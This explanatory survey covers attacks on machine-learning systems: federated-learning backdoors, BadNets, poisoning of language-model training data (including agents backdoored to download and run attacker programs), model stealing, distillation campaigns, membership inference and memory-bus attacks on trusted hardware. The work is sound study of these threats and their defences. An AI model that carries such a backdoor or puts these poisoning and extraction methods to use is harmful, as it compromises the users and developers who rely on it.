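A benchmark in which everybody takes part in every round suits ten hospitals better than a million phones. If the server draws only some of the clients, the attackers often miss out. With 5 malicious clients among 100, and 10 drawn per round, the chance that a round includes none of them is

$$\frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.58$$

Exactly one malicious client is drawn in 34% of rounds, and two or more are drawn in only about 8%. A malicious client supplies about a tenth of the average, because its update is averaged with those of nine others.

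Many published attacks rely on much luckier draws than this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% probability of getting at least four among the ten selected in a round. Their calculation treats each draw as independent, but a server wouldn't pick the same client twice in a round, so the exact number is 69.

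They also point out that the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. This is right for one particular client but too low for an attacker who controls several. With five malicious clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds is about 1.2%, and such a run will probably happen over 500 rounds.

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues reran published backdoor attacks with 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. Each round used 10 of the clients. Malicious clients could share information with each other but could not see honest updates or enlarge their own updates, which weakens model replacement. The clients' data were uneven, slower devices did less training, and some clients disconnected before sending an update. The server used plain federated averaging without any defence, because most of the platforms that Chen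 and colleagues surveyed do the same.

For comparison, they ran the attacks under ideal conditions with equal clients, and there several attacks came close to complete success on many of the datasets. Under the practical conditions the results depended on the data:

- On CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.
- On Texas hospital discharge records, only the edge-case attack worked consistently. It plants its backdoor in unusual inputs that honest clients' data rarely contain. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and a distributed attack, which splits the trigger among the malicious clients, did much worse.
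- On shopping records, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement mostly failed.
- On handwritten characters, success varied a lot from round to round, as it did on the photographs and both sets of records.

Adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, but one that varies much more than the literature suggests.

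They also object to the usual practice of measuring an attack's success only in the last round of training. They propose averaging its success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting the standard deviation as well. If an attack alternates between 95% and 15% from round to round and happens to finish on 95%, the usual method gives 95%, while theirs gives an average of 55% with a standard deviation of 40 points. They also want the model's normal accuracy reported, since an operator would probably notice a backdoor that ruins the model, as the distributed attack did on the shopping records.

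This is a good argument about what attackers can rely on, but it is less reassuring for users, because an operator could release the model after a round in which the backdoor happens to work. Reporting averages over many rounds without the spread would hide that risk.

The cause of the difference is somewhat uncertain. The two conditions, as Chen and colleagues define them, differ in how uneven the clients' data, devices and connections are, so comparing them can't show how much protection random selection gives, although the researchers offer it as part of the explanation. They also leave out the results for general damage. The experiment would be hard to repeat because they do not specify the triggers or the share of each malicious client's data that they poisoned.

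### A dishonest trainer

A provider that trains the whole model has all the data and the training code, and no honest party's updates dilute its changes to the model. An attacker in federated learning may have to wait to be selected for a round and get past an aggregation rule, but the provider does not. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this threat. In its scenario, a customer specifies the network, sends the training data and accepts the trained model if it is accurate enough on examples the provider has never seen. The provider may add training examples, change the training settings or set the parameters by hand.

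Gu and colleagues began with MNIST digits. They copied some of the training pictures, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. On normal pictures, the error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a customer checking accuracy on such pictures would have accepted every network. On pictures with the added pixel, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

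Gu and colleagues then trained a detector for American traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on it. Three different stickers worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs. Average accuracy on signs without stickers was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on it and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

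Their last experiment simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American detector and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on normal Swedish signs, slightly better than one built from a clean American detector, but 61.6% when the sticker was present. An attacker could strengthen the backdoor before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues found the neurons that responded only to the sticker and multiplied their input weights by 20, which reduced accuracy to 68.3% on normal signs and 45.1% on signs with the sticker. The user left the early layers unchanged, as was common at the time, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive retraining of the whole network.

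### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Even an honest trainer can produce a backdoored model if strangers supply the data. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them.

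Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Even 0.1% of a large model's training text is an enormous amount, so large models seemed safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues showed that the percentage hardly matters. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

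The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

So clean text did not dilute this backdoor the way honest clients dilute a malicious update. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to behave normally after the trigger. In federated learning, Neurotoxin similarly targets parameters that honest clients seldom change.

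A model that prints gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get web pages past a developer's crawler and filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how an attacker might do this. It notes that earlier work on planting such text often concentrated on Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set.

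Poisoning fine-tuning data gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. That is 90 examples out of 24,500 in total, few enough for one dishonest contractor to write. The poisoned models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

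### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Poisoned web pages would matter much less if the developer's own fine-tuning removed backdoors from pretraining. Souly and colleagues found some evidence that it can when they further trained models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly eliminated it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training taught the models the opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples.

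In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary fine-tuning and got a more worrying result. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. Then they used only clean data to fine-tune each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was an instruction to download a program from the attacker's website and run it.

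One trigger was an odd string of punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could turn up on that company's machines without any help from the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once:

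| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but a widely used agent would make many attempts. If the steep rise with model size continues, much larger models would be more exposed, but this is an extrapolation, since four billion parameters is still small.

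The most effective poisoned documents mentioned in passing that the agent runs the command, in an ordinary-looking software note or manual, rather than showing it do so. The model later acted on these descriptions. A filter that looks for sample conversations would miss such documents because they contain none.

The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the attack by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still ran the command some of the time. The number of documents needed for a reliable attack of this kind is therefore still unknown.

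Fine-tuning on preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made almost no difference to the agents. It had more effect in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the worked reasoning that some models learn from. Training a small model afterwards on 10,000 correct and incorrect mathematical solutions made the attack less successful, but the attack still worked more than half the time, and the model became worse at reasoning.

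### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary tests of a model's abilities do not help detect the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored an average of 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Poisoned agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses to comparable requests without the trigger. Straight after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked even with the trigger, because the models had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. It began to work once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. A customer could therefore test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then make the backdoor work by fine-tuning the model.

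Souly and colleagues review more specialised methods of detecting backdoors. Some scan a model's inputs for improbable strings, but harmless inputs often contain these too, and a trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a file path with a company's name in it. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from suspicious neurons, or train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to their trigger, a sticker, but they had designed the sticker and could compare pictures with and without it. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. The proofs on undetectable backdoors showed that, for some simple kinds of model, no efficient search would find the backdoor even with full access to the parameters.

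The remaining option is to check the training data, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found an unexpected difficulty. They told a language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

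Clean data thus made the poison stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs examples both with and without the name. If every list comes with the name Michael, the model cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the task, and training tends to attach the hidden trait to the task. From lists for other users, the model can learn that the task alone does not call for German, so it attaches the trait to the name. In their tests, removing the name from the poisoned lists made the effect disappear.

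The effect also occurs in image classification, without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 mislabelled digits, each with a white patch. The classifier gave the false label to 9.8% of patched digits from classes it had not seen patched in training. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

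An auditor who trains a small model on only a supplier's batch of data might see nothing wrong and approve the batch. These results mean that the auditor should train on the batch together with the clean data the customer plans to use. Even then, the test would reveal the German answers only if somebody asked a question as Michael.

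## Stealing models and probing training data through prediction services

Unlike poisoning, which requires some way to influence training, copying a model or finding out whose records it was trained on may require only an account with the service that hosts it and enough money for the queries. Researchers have tried both query-based attacks on commercial services, using the same interface as paying customers.

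### Solving for the parameters

In 2016, Google, Amazon, BigML and others ran services that trained a model on a customer's data and then used it to answer queries. Some let the customer charge others for each prediction. The predictions usually came with a probability. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that these probabilities can be enough to reconstruct the model.

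The easiest target is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds an intercept β and turns the total into a probability $p$. The attacker can undo the last step by calculating the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + \beta$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. For a model with two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
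|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 | First weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | Second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker can now answer new queries without paying. For the input (1, 1), the copy gives log-odds of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 81.8%, the same as the original would give.

When a model's equations are linear, copying it takes $d + 1$ queries, where $d$ is its number of inputs, regardless of how much data its owner trained it on. The two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tried needed 41 queries on average, and copying one would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

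A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests, has no such equations. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the probability to recognise which branch an input had reached. If a patient aged 50 gets 0.83 and an otherwise identical patient aged 70 gets 0.91, the tree must test for an age threshold between 50 and 70. The attacker can find that threshold by repeatedly halving the interval.

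"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" describes attacks on two live services. On BigML, the researchers copied a credit-scoring tree with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. On Amazon, they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries for 7 cents and an income classifier with 1,485 queries for 15 cents. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they knew more than a thief might, such as the type of model. But they had to work out how Amazon sorted numeric inputs into ranges. Those ranges reveal something about the training data, because Amazon puts an equal share of the records in each.

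A copied model can also reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks on the training data. An earlier attack could rebuild a recognisable face from a face-recognition model, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model of 40 people's faces with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth of what the earlier attack would need for 40 people, and then rebuilt all 40 faces from the copy on their own computers.

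### Training a substitute

If the service returns only a label, such as "high risk", the attacker can train a substitute model on its answers:

1. Send random inputs and record the labels.
2. Train a model on these pairs.
3. Find inputs that the substitute is unsure about, and send those to the service.
4. Retrain on all the answers so far, and repeat.

Inputs the model is unsure about lie near the boundary between two answers, so their labels are the most informative. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 827 queries to build substitutes that agreed with two-class linear models on over 99% of inputs. Copying models with more classes took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as when the service returned probabilities.

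Copying small neural networks took 108,200 queries to reach 99.2% agreement with the originals on test data, and choosing the inputs carefully hardly helped. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying with so many queries would be cheaper than paying for the service. But an attacker may not need such a close copy. Their paper cites another team whose substitute models agreed with the original only about 80% of the time and could still be used to design inputs that fooled it.

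### One layer of a production language model

Large language models have too many parameters and layers to solve for all of them this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked only the last layer, which turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while $h$, the hidden dimension, is usually a few thousand.

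The scores therefore cannot vary independently. Suppose $h$ is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the third score is always the sum of the other two. Three prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (4, 0, 4) and (1, 5, 6). The third answer is 5 times the first minus 2.25 times the second, and every further answer is also a combination of those two. The attacker learns $h$ by counting the independent answers. The same answers reveal the layer's parameters, except for an unknown mixing of the $h$ numbers that feed into it.

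No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias $B$ to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token $R$. If $z$ is a score and $y$ the log-probability returned, then for each of the four tokens $i$

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

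Repeating this across the vocabulary gives all the scores relative to $R$, which is enough for the attack.

With OpenAI's permission, they found the hidden dimension of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were right, a check outsiders rarely get. Extracting the whole layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the dimension cost up to $800, and they estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They did not extract those layers, to keep the parameters secure.

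OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider could forbid requests that both use a bias and ask for log-probabilities, but Carlini and colleagues adapted their attack to work without log-probabilities, at about ten times the cost. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but customers use that option to control what a model writes.

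Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath the one they had recovered, and they knew of no immediate practical use for that layer. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. The extraction that AI laboratories reported in 2026 was distillation, which targeted the models' answers and reasoning rather than their parameters.

### Distillation campaigns

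Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is substitute training on a large scale, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, and Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard practice.

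Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to three companies and says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a later accusation against Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a much higher number for Alibaba and says that seven Chinese laboratories had run campaigns since February.

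| Company accused | Anthropic's count of exchanges | Period or date of report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Alibaba, first count | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba, second count | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

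The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. They average roughly 640,000 and 1.6 million exchanges a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

Individual requests looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic linked accounts to companies using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other firms.

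According to Anthropic, Alibaba added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. The September report also says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. This is a privacy problem because some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and the users may never have chosen to use Claude.

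Anthropic can count the requests on its own service, but outsiders can't check the counts or who was behind the accounts without its records. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The US government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

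That advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after R1's release in early 2025 and could have contributed only to later versions.

It is also hard to tell how much the copied answers helped. Anthropic says they were used in three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. It also says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure, because a stronger model's outputs sometimes make the model trained on them worse. So the counts are reasonable evidence of large-scale copying, but they don't show how much of a rival model's ability came from Claude.

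### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference uses the same kind of access to learn about people instead of the model. A model is often more confident about records it trained on than about new ones. The attacker has to learn what that difference looks like without seeing the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target:

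1. Collect data similar to the target's training data, and train several shadow models on different parts of it, if possible on the same cloud service.
2. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the answers "in" or "out".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
4. Query the target with the record of interest and give its answer to the classifier.

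They tested this on models they had trained with Google's and Amazon's services, whose inner workings they could not see. Half the records they tested had been in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Precision is the share of records the attack called members that really were:

| Model trained by Google | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
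|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack worked best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training records than on new ones. Models with more classes also leaked more, partly because each answer contains more numbers. Overfitting does not explain all of the leakage, since one of Amazon's models for the purchase data was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. Neither company revealed what type of model it had trained, so Shokri and colleagues could not determine why.

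An attacker without data similar to the training set can use the target model to create some. Shokri and colleagues started from random purchase records and kept changing them until Google's model classified them confidently. With shadow models trained on these synthetic records, the attack had a precision of 89.6% but found only about half the members of the training set. Generating each record took 156 queries on average, or about 4.7 million for all 30,000. *ML-Leaks* (2018) made the attack easier by using a single shadow model and removing the need to know the target's structure.

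### How researchers score the attack now

A test in which half the records are members overstates how precise the attack would be when members are rarer. On the 100-class purchase data, the attack found 99.4% of members, and its precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If an attacker had a list of 10,000 shoppers, of whom only 100 were in the training data, the attack would flag about 99 members and 680 non-members, so only 13% of the shoppers it flagged would be members.

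*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) argued for fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack finds, at that level. An attack that confidently identifies a few people can do serious harm even if its average accuracy is close to guessing. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate an attack can reach at a given false-positive rate.

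Large language models are harder targets, probably because they are trained on most of their text only a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) attacked language models with up to a billion parameters by training many reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models. In realistic settings, the attack ranked a member above a non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is an average, so some texts may be much more exposed. The researchers could measure success only because they had trained the targets themselves. Someone testing a commercial model usually doesn't know what was in its training data, so they can't tell which guesses were right.

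### Defences at the interface

As a defense, a service can round its probabilities. Rounded to whole percentages, the probabilities from the logistic regression above would be 62%, 92% and 38%. The attacker would then calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49, which is still a good copy. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Rounding worked better for some decision trees because it made different branches harder to tell apart.

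Hiding the probabilities also gives limited protection against membership inference. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that changes a record slightly and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Labels tend to be more stable for records the model trained on. The attack worked about as well as attacks that used probabilities.

Query limits would not stop someone from copying a small model with a thousand queries, and membership inference needs just one query per record if the attacker has suitable shadow data. Large campaigns need many more queries but can spread them across accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

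Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts, but its February post gives no figures for how well they work. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and quotes the company as measuring it in extracted reasoning tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests the system blocks.

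Anthropic has also stopped many customers from editing the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning. Distillers use this technique, but it also has legitimate uses.

Attackers have strong reasons to adapt to these defences. The September report describes a laboratory that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The October figures may therefore not hold as attackers adapt, and they presumably leave out any extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

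The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, though they also say that companies that distill models already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. It may help prove that a model was copied, since a student model trained on that text can inherit the pattern, but it doesn't prevent copying. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested adaptive attackers, who removed the watermark by paraphrasing the training text in a targeted way or by cancelling the pattern while the student generated text.

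Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely. Shokri and colleagues compared two Amazon settings, and the one with stronger regularisation leaked more. But that setting also made up to 100 passes through the data instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* found that strong regularisation and differential privacy were the only known defences that stopped all the attacks tested. Differential privacy did so even when ε was too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

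Neither result shows that these methods prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this for differential privacy with a training procedure that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's record, but an attacker could still copy it with $d + 1$ queries.

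## Tests of protected hardware and encrypted computation

Someone who queries a hosted model learns only what its answers reveal, but the provider can normally read everything in the computer's memory. Trusted execution environments and encrypted computation are meant to keep the provider from reading this data. Trusted execution environments run very large models at close to normal speed, but researchers keep finding ways to break their protections. Encrypted computation is much slower, but it relies on the mathematical guarantees described earlier instead of on a chip's defences.

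### How a trusted execution environment works

On servers, the main designs are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's older SGX, which protects a single program. A hospital could train its readmission model in a protected virtual machine like this:

1. The hospital stores its records in the cloud in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything the machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor never receives.
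3. As the machine's software loads, the processor calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing one line of that software would change the measurement.
4. The hospital asks for attestation. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
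5. If everything matches, the hospital sends its key over an encrypted connection that should end inside the protected machine. The machine decrypts the records and starts training.

The hospital never sees the machine and relies only on the attestation report, so an attacker who can forge a report can get the key by requesting it.

Most training also needs graphics processors, which lie outside the main processor's protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA extends that protection to them. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode and signs its own report. It releases the session keys only after both reports pass their checks. The hardware then encrypts data passing between the main processor and the graphics processors, and between graphics processors.

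### When the slowdown is large

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors. Protection hardly slowed calculations inside a graphics processor. The delays came from moving data and commands in and out of the processor.

Each command from the main processor took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software issued about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. The added time stays the same when a step serves more users at once, so a busy service loses a smaller share of its time.

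Serving software normally reads each new token back while the graphics processor starts on the next one. In confidential mode, an unpatched program had to finish reading before the processor could start, and this wait reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 34% to 39%. After patching the software and bundling the commands, Asad and Grunseid served a 72-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor with a typical loss of about 1% and a worst-case loss of 6.5%.

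Larger models run on several graphics processors, which have to exchange encrypted data. A model with 229 billion parameters spread over eight processors lost about 3% of its speed in the main test. The loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers, because most of the exchange happens while the model reads the prompt. The largest model tested, with 397 billion parameters, lost 11% on prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 2% on prompts of about 32,000.

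Training requires constant data exchange. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on a single server, one training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. With the less precise FP8 number format, the increase was 24%. They did not test training across many servers, which probably slows down more because confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between graphics processors and network cards. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of a small slowdown.

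*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on one rented graphics processor of the previous generation. The first token arrived 22% later for a model with 7 billion parameters and 28% later for one with 30 billion. Total throughput fell by 15% and 17.5% respectively. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure. Unpatched software may explain much of the loss, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went. They advise customers to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity and then test their own model.

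### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires to the memory modules. Since 2025, several teams have placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, on those wires. The encryption has two weaknesses that they could exploit without breaking it.

Intel's newer memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose one location holds either "yes" or "no", and these appear on the memory bus as 7F and C2. An attacker who has matched them once can look up every later value at that location. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel moved to the weaker, deterministic kind to protect up to a terabyte.

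The encryption also lacks freshness. The processor can decrypt what it reads, but it can't tell whether this is the latest version.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Protected memory in Intel SGX; attestation in AMD SEV-SNP |
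| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Protected memory and attestation in Intel TDX; reliable memory in AMD SEV-SNP |

The costs for the first two come from The Hacker News (2025). WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM redirects addresses, so the attacker can record encrypted data and replay it. On AMD's system, the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, and the processor then certified the malicious machine as legitimate (Keysight, 2025).

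TEE.fail damaged attestation more than reading one customer's memory would have, because Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates and could then sign reports for any computer. In the hospital's case, an unprotected computer could present a valid report and receive the key to the records. The researchers also reused an NVIDIA report from a different computer, and ran a language-model application that passed both checks although it was unprotected.

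*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness. If a location holds 5 and the processor writes 8, the interposer makes the memory module discard the write without the processor detecting it. The processor later reads 5, which still decrypts correctly. The researchers used this on the tables that determine which memory a TDX virtual machine may use. Intel's firmware clears a new table before using it, but they dropped the writes that clear it. The table therefore kept entries they had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to any part of memory.

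They could then try to switch another customer's machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success each time, and copy its memory in readable form. They could also give a backdoored machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so that Intel's firmware issued a valid report for it. An optional TDX setting, cryptographic integrity, stops the debug attack but not the forged measurement.

These results contradict Asad and Grunseid's statement that the hardware detects replayed memory. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security.

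### Whether physical access should count

The manufacturers say these attacks are outside the threat their products address. Intel (2025) states that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel repeats this position for the newer memory in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix either.

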